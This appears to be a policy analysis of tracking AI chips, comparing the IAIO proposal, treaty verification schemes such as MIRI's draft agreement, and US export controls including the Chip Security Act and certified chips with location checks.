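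Aviation and shipping rules have the advantage that the party being checked needs something from the state doing the checking. An airline that wants to sell tickets to New York has to fly its aircraft there, where American officials can identify the aircraft by its registration and refuse it permission to land. Officials can likewise check a ship that enters their port. The IAIO would have the same advantage for imports, because a company that wants to sell AI products to a member state needs access to that state's market. It would not have this advantage for exports, because a smuggled chip never has to return to the country that exported it.

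### Reasons to start without tracking

Trager and colleagues never explain why they made tracking optional, but from the reasons they give for the rest of their design, one can infer a case for leaving tracking out at first.

The best practical argument for leaving tracking optional is probably that a smaller agreement is easier to reach. Under the IAIO proposal, a few major players could begin without a treaty. The hope was that states would settle the structure within six months of a global summit, and the proposal cites the 52 governments that negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. A registry seems likely to slow this down, because governments would have to agree on who may read it and whether foreign inspectors may enter data centres. But the first global summit on AI safety took place in November 2023, and three years later there is no IAIO, so tracking can't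 be the only obstacle.

Another reason for leaving tracking optional is its cost to poorer states, although the proposal makes this argument about monitoring companies. A small country may not be able to afford a technical AI regulator, so the IAIO would monitor companies there at the country's request. Extending the argument to chip tracking is an inference, and a fairly weak one, because a country with three data centres would have little to track. The burden would be heavier for a small country with a large resale trade, which is also where tracking would be most useful.

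The proposal also aims to protect company secrets. International staff who examined leading AI companies might learn their algorithms, and hackers might steal whatever the IAIO stored, so national regulators would act as a firewall between the companies and the IAIO. A chip registry would expose much less because it contains no algorithms, though it could still reveal a company's plans. That risk hardly justifies having no records, but it is a reason to keep the detailed ones with national regulators, who have them anyway.

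Their most original argument is that enforcement can be made the default. International agreements are often weak because punishing a violator also hurts the state that does it, so each state would prefer that another did. Under the strong version of the IAIO, every member's law already contains the trade restrictions, which apply to any uncertified state unless governments act to change them. States would therefore have to act together to stop enforcement rather than to start it. The authors admit that this version would need more political will to launch, and that if a key market left, others could follow until the regime fell back to the basic version or collapsed.

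Automatic penalties help only after somebody has discovered a violation, so these incentives may not be enough for the IAIO to manage without tracking. Import violations are easier to discover than export violations because the seller has to present the product and its paperwork, which provides an obvious time to check, whereas an export violation may take place two sales later in another country.

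### A certified state that resells chips

Suppose the IAIO has certified Brazil, and a broker in São Paulo orders 12,000 AI chips from an American seller. The seller confirms that Brazil is certified and ships the chips. The broker delivers 10,000 to Brazilian data centres and sends the other 2,000 in small lots to a buyer in an uncertified state, with invoices made out to Brazilian shell companies.

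If these chips are about as fast as an H100 and run at 40% utilisation, the buyer could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP in the example licence in about 15 days. The import condition would deter the buyer only if the buyer hoped to sell AI products to member states, so it would not deter a government that wanted the chips for surveillance or a company that sold only at home.

Under basic enforcement, the resale might not break Brazilian law, because Brazil could hold a certificate without restricting its own exports. American re-export rules might still apply. Under strong enforcement, Brazil would have to forbid the sale, but its officials would also have to notice it. The data-centre licence wouldn't help them much, because it covers chips that data centres buy from chipmakers, and the broker doesn't run a data centre. To find the missing 2,000 chips, Brazil would need reports from everyone who holds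 or resells chips in quantity, which amounts to a national registry.

By the paper's own test, chips under an export condition need chain-of-custody records. H100s are interchangeable, so without a record of serial numbers nobody could trace a chip found in the uncertified state to the broker who sold it.

Other proposals that depend on withholding chips do include tracking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny the most advanced chips to states outside it and would use unique IDs, a registry and chain-of-custody reports from suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regime modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and each enforces them through its own export agency. The proposed regime would also check that nobody diverts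 the chips after approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and would forbid any transfer of AI chips that an international body had not authorised and tracked.

### National records, audited by the IAIO

Trager and colleagues could best reply that Brazil can track the chips itself and the IAIO can audit whether it does. This fits their design well because the IAIO would already assess whether a state can enforce its rules, and a state that can't account for its imported chips is not enforcing an export ban. The FATF similarly checks whether countries require banks to keep records, rather than keeping those records itself.

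Audits could work with national registries instead of a central one. For example, Brazil's registry might list 200,000 chips, of which 2,000 (1%) are missing because a broker only claimed to have sold them to Brazilian customers. Auditors who checked about 300 listed chips at random would very probably find at least one missing. They would need permission to visit the listed sites only during the audit, and they could leave the detailed records in Brazil.

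Brazil could also begin before the technology for checking chips remotely is complete. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce in roughly a year to check the location, users and uses of exported chips. They wrote with American export controls in mind, but expect the same methods to help monitor international agreements.

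The reply is weaker if the broker never reported the 2,000 chips to Brazil, because random checks would then find every listed chip in its place. Only a comparison with the American record of 12,000 chips shipped would reveal the omission. So members would at least have to exchange shipment records every few months. If they waited years, the chips would be worn out or obsolete before anyone noticed they were missing.

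It is weaker still if the Brazilian government is involved in the resale. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls can easily survive if a member later decides to break the agreement. The IAIO could withdraw Brazil's certificate, but this would not bring back the chips, whereas an aviation downgrade affects every new route an airline wants to open. Losing future supplies would still hurt Brazil, because at the current rate of growth, a country that received no new chips would lose half its share of the world's computing power in about nine months.

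Tracking is optional for an IAIO that has only the import condition. Once members add the export condition, somebody has to track chips, but members can still choose whether the IAIO or the states do it. The better choice may depend on how many states have joined. Five founding members could compare shipment records directly, since they form only ten pairs. With fifty members there would be 1,225 pairs, and a shared registry would probably be less work.

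## The case for making tracking compulsory

The IAIO would restrict trade with states that fall short of its standards. Other proposals would directly forbid anyone in any country to train a model above an agreed size. Their supporters argue that inspectors can check such a limit only if they know where the chips are.

### The hidden data centre

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a state declares 200,000 AI chips, each about as fast as an H100. Inspectors visit every declared data centre and confirm that the chips are only running old models. But the state has another 10,000 of these chips in a building it never declared. At 40% utilisation, a training run on them would pass the limit in about three days, and the inspectors would see no sign of it. More thorough checks at the declared sites wouldn't help, because a government planning a forbidden run would do it elsewhere.

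Scher and Thiergart write that governments can be confident nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else.

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject tracking only newly made chips in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, and they think the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would be easier, and those chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power, but 10,000 hidden older chips can do the same training run however many others the world has built since. The researchers also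 doubt that voluntary registration would work, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back.

The argument does not account for other signs, such as power lines, that might reveal a hidden data centre without a chip count. How likely they are to do so depends on where a treaty sets its limit, because that determines how large the site has to be.

### Four proposals

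Yonadav Shavit proposed an early design in 2023. Scher and Thiergart cite his work on a chip registry and on rerunning part of a developer's declared work to see whether the results match. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes another element, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts treaty articles for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

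The table compares Shavit's scheme with three later ones: Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, the "Pause Button" of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and MIRI's draft treaty.

| Proposal | Items counted | Threshold | Who counts | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's scheme | AI chips, with owner and location | Large training runs | A regulator or auditor | A chip that misses a challenge comes under suspicion |
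| Secure Chips Agreement | State-of-the-art AI chips, from factory to destruction | Extra scrutiny of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP; no fixed number of chips | Makers, sellers and resellers report; auditors check at random | The state cannot import advanced chips until it complies |
| Pause Button | AI chips, chipmaking tools and components, and cloud customers | For example, 10²⁵ FLOP per run or 10²⁰ operations per second per cluster | Companies report; an international body oversees them | Seizure of chips, fines, and hardware that halts the run |
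| MIRI's draft | All new AI chips, and every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP; a ban above 10²⁴ | Each state, a joint technical body, and the US and China separately | More monitoring, loss of hardware or sanctions; as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

Belfield's scheme would affect the fewest organisations. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, which few companies can afford. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customers. But these six companies don't include Huawei or the smaller resellers.

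The Pause Button gives examples of thresholds that regulators might use, but they are poorly matched. A cluster at the speed threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second contains about 100,000 H100s. The Brazilian cloud company's 10,000 chips could pass the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, but a registry that listed only clusters above the speed threshold would miss them.

MIRI's draft bases its cluster-size threshold on the size of the training runs it bans. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just below the threshold would therefore be of little use for a banned run.

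Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so a household would need dozens of computers to reach the threshold. Start-ups and university laboratories could reach it much more easily, especially with newer chips. Seven of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would be enough, because each is on average as fast as 2.5 H100s.

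MIRI's draft treaty would forbid all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, where Trager and colleagues suggested that states might require a licence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level. Under the draft, people could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. MIRI concedes, most recently in the July 2026 conference version, that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

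### How the strictest version would work

MIRI's draft proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate monitoring. It makes sense to start with the factories, since collecting old chips achieves little while new ones leave unrecorded. A factory that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Normally, members could sell chips to one another, with tracking, but would refuse to sell them to anyone else. The coalition could also cap annual production, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave the coalition. If production proved impossible to monitor, the alternative would be to ban it.

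Each member would gather its existing chips into declared sites. It would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and send the technical body a register of the chips, including their locations, serial numbers and network connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

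Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the estimates in the paper's appendix, where monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100, but could take two years for the smallest. Most chips would still come under monitoring quickly, because relatively few sites hold the vast majority of them.

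Chips would be moved into declared sites because they cannot yet report on themselves securely. The authors think that ideal hardware for this is two to five years away, and that retrofitting old chips would take one to two years if inspectors already knew where they were. So even a regime intended to rely on secure hardware later would need to find the chips first. But Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong on-chip mechanisms might eventually remove the need to know where chips are, in which case tracking might need to be compulsory only for a time.

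Once the chips were in declared sites, inspectors could visit them. In an earlier version of the draft, Article V of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single international agency would have overseen this. The later version gives a larger role to the United States and China, which would each verify compliance independently and receive everything the technical body learned.

A member that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the coalition's decision, and officials from a member state could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. This procedure may be the weakest part of the draft. Each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. No state would face more than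 20 challenge inspections a year. National intelligence would have to make up for these limits.

The final step is to verify what the declared chips are doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun declared work. They could also require network cables fast enough for running finished models but too slow for training new ones. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

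### Finding a data centre without a chip count

MIRI's researchers rated how useful several kinds of evidence would be to foreign inspectors, based on their own judgement rather than tests. The training times again assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records | Whistleblowers |
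|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |

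Estimates of the largest site a state could hide are rough. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, and that searching for data centres might work above 50,000. MIRI's draft, which Scher co-wrote, gives a lower threshold. It estimates that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection at 1,000 is uncertain. Neither work tests its figures, so a cautious treaty designer would assume that a state could hide at least 5,000 chips in one place.

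Power use is a good clue only when looking for large sites. According to Scher and Thiergart, 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and most data-centre power goes to computing other than AI, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. Naval nuclear reactors could also power a site without a visible grid connection.

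A site with hundreds of thousands of chips is harder to disguise than a smaller one because it needs large transmission lines. Satellite images show these lines and would also show the work of burying them. Aluminium smelters draw power on a similar scale, so the MIRI researchers suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

The sites that inspectors need to find are also getting smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, and that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall nearly fivefold a year, so a project that needs 100 megawatts today would need less than 1 megawatt in three years. MIRI's draft would restrict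 research on AI algorithms partly for this reason.

Chip records can reveal undeclared chips at sites of any size. If a state has received 10,000 more chips than it declares, the gap is the same whether the missing chips are in one building or a hundred, and that gap gives intelligence services a reason to look for them. The MIRI researchers expect even a secret government project to have bought its chips through channels that were traceable at some point.

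Smuggled chips, or chips from an undeclared factory, may not appear in any record. Finding them would depend on other evidence, and people may be the best source. A data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, suppliers and AI researchers, any of whom might report it. MIRI's draft would require members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. MIRI expects many to come forward because it assumes that states would sign such a treaty only if people were widely worried about AI. Relying on whistleblowers would work less well in a country where few people shared that worry or where speaking out was very dangerous.

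The case for counting chips is strongest when the limit on training is low. On MIRI's assumptions, 5,000 hidden H100s would pass its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days, and even 100 could do so in four months. The 5,000 chips would need more than three years to match Grok 4's training run, so a treaty that set its limit at that level could rely much more on satellites and power data, at least for now and as long as no state could combine several hidden sites.

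### Which milder rules need a chip count

A government that does not want to ban large training runs might see no reason to count chips, and it would be right about some of the milder rules now in force or under discussion.

Usage reports, in which a data centre accounts for what its chips have done, require an accurate count of the chips. Over 90 days, the Brazilian company's 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose it can explain 20 million of them. At 40% utilisation, the other 1.6 million are enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company cannot have done an unreported run above 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips. But if it really has 15,000 chips, the unexplained time rises to 12.4 million chip-hours, enough for almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the report no longer rules out such a run. Shavit's random challenges also depend on a count, because the auditor needs a complete list of chips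 to choose from.

Licences for large training runs have the same weakness as a ban, since a developer can do an unlicensed run in an undeclared data centre. This matters less when a government is regulating companies on its own territory, because it can use its police, courts and tax records, and the companies' employees can report them. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. A chip count would still be useful there, but it becomes necessary when rival states agree not to allow unlicensed runs, because a government could help to hide one.

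A count of chips is useful but not necessary for enforcing a rule that companies must give notice of large training runs. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only 5 to 10 of the biggest companies, and a regulator can ask each of them about its plans. A registry would help the regulator check their answers. If a company held 40,000 new chips but had reported no large run for a year, the regulator could ask how it was using them. The company might have a good answer, such as serving existing models to customers.

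A regulator hardly needs a count of chips to require safety tests before release, because it can see that a company is offering a model to the public and can demand test results wherever the training took place. It is harder to make sure that the company submitted the same model it is selling. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip and checking that the model's code and weights match those in use. A chip registry would not help with that, though it might help the regulator find a powerful model that a company had trained and kept for internal use. It also would not help much with enforcing rules on protecting models from theft, because the regulator already knows which developers to inspect.

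A chip count also does little to control small models that people can already download. Scher and Thiergart point out that some of these can run on a personal laptop, which no registry of AI chips would list.

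## The case for tracking as a tool of national export controls

MIRI's treaty would need the United States and China to agree before any chips were counted. The United States can track the chips it exports without a treaty, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and American law already restricts who may buy them. The case for doing so is that tracking would help enforce those restrictions, whether or not states ever sign an agreement on AI.

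Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 12,000 chips under a licence that forbids re-export to China. Before delivery, the American seller can check the company's owners, address and customers. After delivery, the seller would have no routine way of noticing if 600 of the chips were shipped to Shenzhen. BIS could send an officer to inspect the data centre, but it would need a reason to pick that one over all the others.

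Even a heavy penalty deters little when few diversions are discovered. If BIS discovers 2% of diversions and fines the owners twice the value of the chips, the expected fine is 4% of the chips' value, which a smuggler's mark-up would easily cover. If tracking raised the discovery rate to 50%, the expected fine would equal the full value of the chips. So tracking can miss many diverted chips and still be worthwhile, as long as it makes diversion unprofitable on average.

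Chip tracking has support in both American parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants a rule that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026.

### What each American rule assumed about chips after sale

American export controls on chips have widened, narrowed and changed method several times since 2022. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, attributes the widening partly to growing evidence of smuggling.

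The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips with military uses, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The controls took effect in phases over the next two weeks and applied to China and a few other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS also offered companies a model certificate for checking their customers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A certificate records what a buyer promises at the time of sale, so anyone who relies on it assumes that the buyer will keep the promise or that someone will report a breach.

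In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to more groups of countries that it lists over national security and missile technology concerns. It couldn't see whether a chip sold to a third country had moved on to China, so it required a licence for sales to the third country as well.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports to some degree for all but 18 countries. A data-centre operator that wanted advance approval for large shipments had to be able to verify that the chips had stayed in the intended country, and BIS named signal delay as one possible method. Small buyers in partly restricted countries could each order up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the rule set no national limit on these orders. According to Burga, smugglers can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, which undermines the rule's assumption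 that small orders didn't need watching. Ten such companies could have ordered 17,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It also moved to rescind the rule, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against further controls. BIS thus gave up its clearest attempt to require proof of location for large shipments.

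In November 2025, the Commerce Department turned to individual deals, authorising up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, according to S&P Global (2025). Both companies must meet security and reporting requirements under BIS's supervision, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Clears Export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Chips*. BIS can plausibly learn a good deal about two large, named buyers this way, but doing the same for hundreds of small ones would be much harder.

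On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra). The rule that followed, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January 2026 (JD Supra). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, and now reviews each application on its merits. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a BIS statement that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

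The review is open only to chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth, and only for direct exports from the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the conditions the exporter must certify. American customers must have enough supply, and the chips for China must not take up factory capacity needed for American orders. Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, but it may test only a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The application must name remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

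The laboratory test before export gives good evidence of what a chip can do. After export, BIS depends mainly on the Chinese buyer to police its own customers, although it reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. None of the terms requires the chips to report their location. Location data would help less here than in Malaysia, because these chips would be in China legally and the concern is who uses them.

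There is little evidence of how well the terms work. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. If the approved chips were each about as fast as an H100, they would equal about 4% of the world stock at the end of 2025, nearly as much as Chinese companies then owned.

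In November 2026 BIS also began to restrict renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had described limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how advanced compute accumulates and what people use it for. That kind of control requires information throughout the chips' working life, which a certificate signed at the time of sale can't provide.

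### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks after sale a general condition of exporting AI chips. Senator Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Under this short bill, every listed chip would need a location-verification mechanism before anyone could export it, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. A redraft of 15 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed more time and more methods. In June 2026 Representative Huizenga offered a much longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

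All three versions start from the chips and computers on BIS's existing control list. The 2026 version limits the requirement to products designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary central processors and network switches.

Despite its name, a "chip security mechanism" doesn't have to be part of a chip. The two later versions permit:

- **On-site audits.** Someone visits the approved destination periodically and takes an inventory.
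- **Certification by an American company.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The 2026 version requires continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal, and lets the Commerce Department accept other certifiers that it finds reliable.
- **Signal checks.** A trusted server checks the chip's location by signal delay, using secure software or firmware.
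- **Other methods.** The Commerce Department can accept anything that would give it significant confidence.

These options would probably divide foreign data centres into two groups. Microsoft could certify the chips in its data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would need an auditor, a signal check or a certifier that the Commerce Department trusted. The requirement to control repair and disposal is sensible because it guards against chips being falsely reported as faulty or retired.

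The three versions differ most in what they would require the Commerce Department to find out:

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 redraft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270 |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
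| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Optional: the final rule may require reports when a check can't confirm that a chip is not diverted |
| Later improvements to the mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible after extending controls to foreign-made chips; seven days' notice to Congress | Possible if tracking unduly burdens American competitiveness, conflicts with national security, and other powers have not dealt with foreign competition; 30 days' notice |

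If the Malaysian company quietly sent 600 chips to Portugal, the May 2025 bill would require a licence holder who learned of the move to report it, because the chips would no longer be at the location in the licence application. Under the June 2026 version, the chips could pass the check, because it looks for destinations of concern, which are countries under an American arms embargo or added by the Commerce Department. The later version is reasonable for keeping chips out of China but less useful for knowing where they are, and a chip's second move may be harder to follow than its first.

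Like the earlier versions, the 2026 version would let the Commerce Department keep a registry of every covered chip's location and current user. The earlier versions would have required only licence holders to report this information. The 2026 version would extend that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding exported chips. But a future Commerce Secretary could decide not to keep a registry, since the bill would not require one.

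Congress also limited how intrusive the mechanisms could be. The July 2025 and June 2026 versions specify that the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip working outside a permitted area. Neither version directs the department to mandate hardware-based location checks. The original bill asked the department to study ways of verifying what chips compute and of altering illicitly acquired chips, but neither subject appears in the June 2026 text. These changes make the Act easier for buyers to accept, but leave its signal checks dependent on chips' existing protection, which Scher and Thiergart considered too weak.

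Chips inside the United States are exempt from the tracking requirement. A smuggler who bought chips in Texas and secretly shipped them to China would be breaking the law, but nobody would have had to install tracking software on them first. Chipmakers might close this gap themselves, since putting the same software on every chip is probably cheaper than maintaining separate versions for domestic and foreign sales.

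### The other bills in the package

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Eastland reported this the next day, citing unnamed sources who said that the three bills had changed little during the final negotiations and that Congress might publish the package within days. The package still had to pass both chambers and become law, which was likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

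If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines unchanged, the report to Congress would be due in late July 2027 and the final rule in late December 2027. If Epoch AI's trend continued, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow about 2.5-fold while exporters waited for the rule.

The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, concerns which chips the United States sells rather than where they go afterwards. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Act, as introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could block them. A ban on selling chips of Blackwell quality to countries of concern was added later. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*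 (2026), posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, a Senate version had cut the ban from two years to 18 months by July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that a revision circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, but Eastland describes the agreed version as lasting at least 18 months. The Act also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.

The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then extend American controls to equipment makers in those countries. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the agreed version would let them do so with American permission. Without some such limit, Chinese factories could make more chips that would not appear in any American record.

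In May 2026 the Senate passed a fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people to report smuggling. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure channel for reports and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible one. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of it, or $5 million to $15 million from a fine of $50 million. Employers could not retaliate against informants. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

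Whistleblower rewards and tracking suit different cases. A signal check can reveal that 600 chips have stopped replying, but not where they went. A warehouse worker may know where they are, and can also report chips that never appeared in any record. The reward is large enough to tempt an accomplice, so each extra person in a smuggling scheme becomes a greater risk to the others. The reward would be worth much less to someone in China whom the bill's ban on retaliation couldn't protect.

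### Larger shipments for buyers who can prove location

Tracking has so far served to tighten a ban, but it could also replace part of one. If BIS blocks sales to a country because it can't tell honest buyers from smugglers, it has less reason to do so when a buyer can prove where its chips are. The original Chip Security Act states that better detection of smuggling might allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partners. All three versions of the act call for the Commerce Department to recommend ways of relaxing controls on chips that have security mechanisms.

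Under a ban, a buyer gains little from a chip that replies reliably to signal checks, apart from avoiding an investigation. But if the next shipment depends on the replies, the buyer has a reason to keep the chips online, fix faults quickly and watch its own staff.

Burga's detailed proposal for conditional export permission would amend the diffusion rule's exception for small orders in countries that BIS trusts less or suspects of being smuggling routes, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A company there could receive only 200 ordinary H100-class chips a year without a licence, but could still receive 1,700 if the chips had a High Security certificate.

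To earn the certificate for a chip model, the maker would have to convince BIS that the chip had at least one of two features. The first would let the maker and BIS check regularly, for example every month, that the chip was not in a forbidden country. BIS could accept this feature from 60 days after publishing the rule. The second would make the chip much less useful for forbidden purposes, for example by slowing its connections to other chips if its licence lapsed. BIS would allow ten months for this second feature because it needs more engineering. Either feature would have to resist or reveal tampering, and the cost of defeating it would have to rise with the number of chips a smuggler had. Makers would report regularly on whether certified chips still met the terms, and BIS could withdraw a certificate.

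A Malaysian start-up that wants 1,000 chips this year could therefore buy 200 ordinary ones and apply for a licence for the other 800, or buy 1,000 certified ones without a licence. Every month a server in Kuala Lumpur would send each certified chip a signed challenge. If 970 chips replied quickly and 30 did not reply at all, BIS would have the serial numbers of those 30 and the date each last replied. Some of them would be broken, but an inspector who visited would know which chips to ask for.

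The maker would have a commercial reason to take part. Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. Certification would allow as many as 1,500 more chips a year for each such customer, worth $37.5 million, without a licence application. The plan's main attraction is that BIS would state what it needs to know and companies would compete to find the cheapest way to prove it.

The lower limit would hinder shell companies less than it seems to. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 ordinary chips would need 50 shell companies instead of six, but even at $5,000 per company, they would cost $250,000, or 0.1% of the value of the chips. It would be harder to find sellers who didn't notice 50 new customers placing similar orders. Smugglers would also choose the ordinary chips, so certification would mostly give BIS better information about buyers who were already fairly honest. That would still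 help, because BIS could then concentrate on the other buyers.

Burga argues that the plan carries little risk because it tightens the limit on ordinary chips and leaves the limit on certified ones unchanged. If someone defeated the security features, controls would be no looser than before. This argument relied on the diffusion rule, which BIS no longer enforces. Without that rule's cap of 1,700 to lower, BIS would have to impose a new limit on buyers in countries such as Malaysia. It could instead relax an existing ban for certified chips, but if the security features then failed, chips would already be in places that the ban would have kept them out of.

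Burga would not offer these terms to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat any such mechanism. The January 2026 policy, by contrast, allows sales to China on conditions that include customer screening and laboratory tests but no location check. The policy covers chips a generation behind the best, which may justify weaker conditions. Even so, the United States now requires less evidence after sale from buyers in China than Burga would require from buyers in Singapore.

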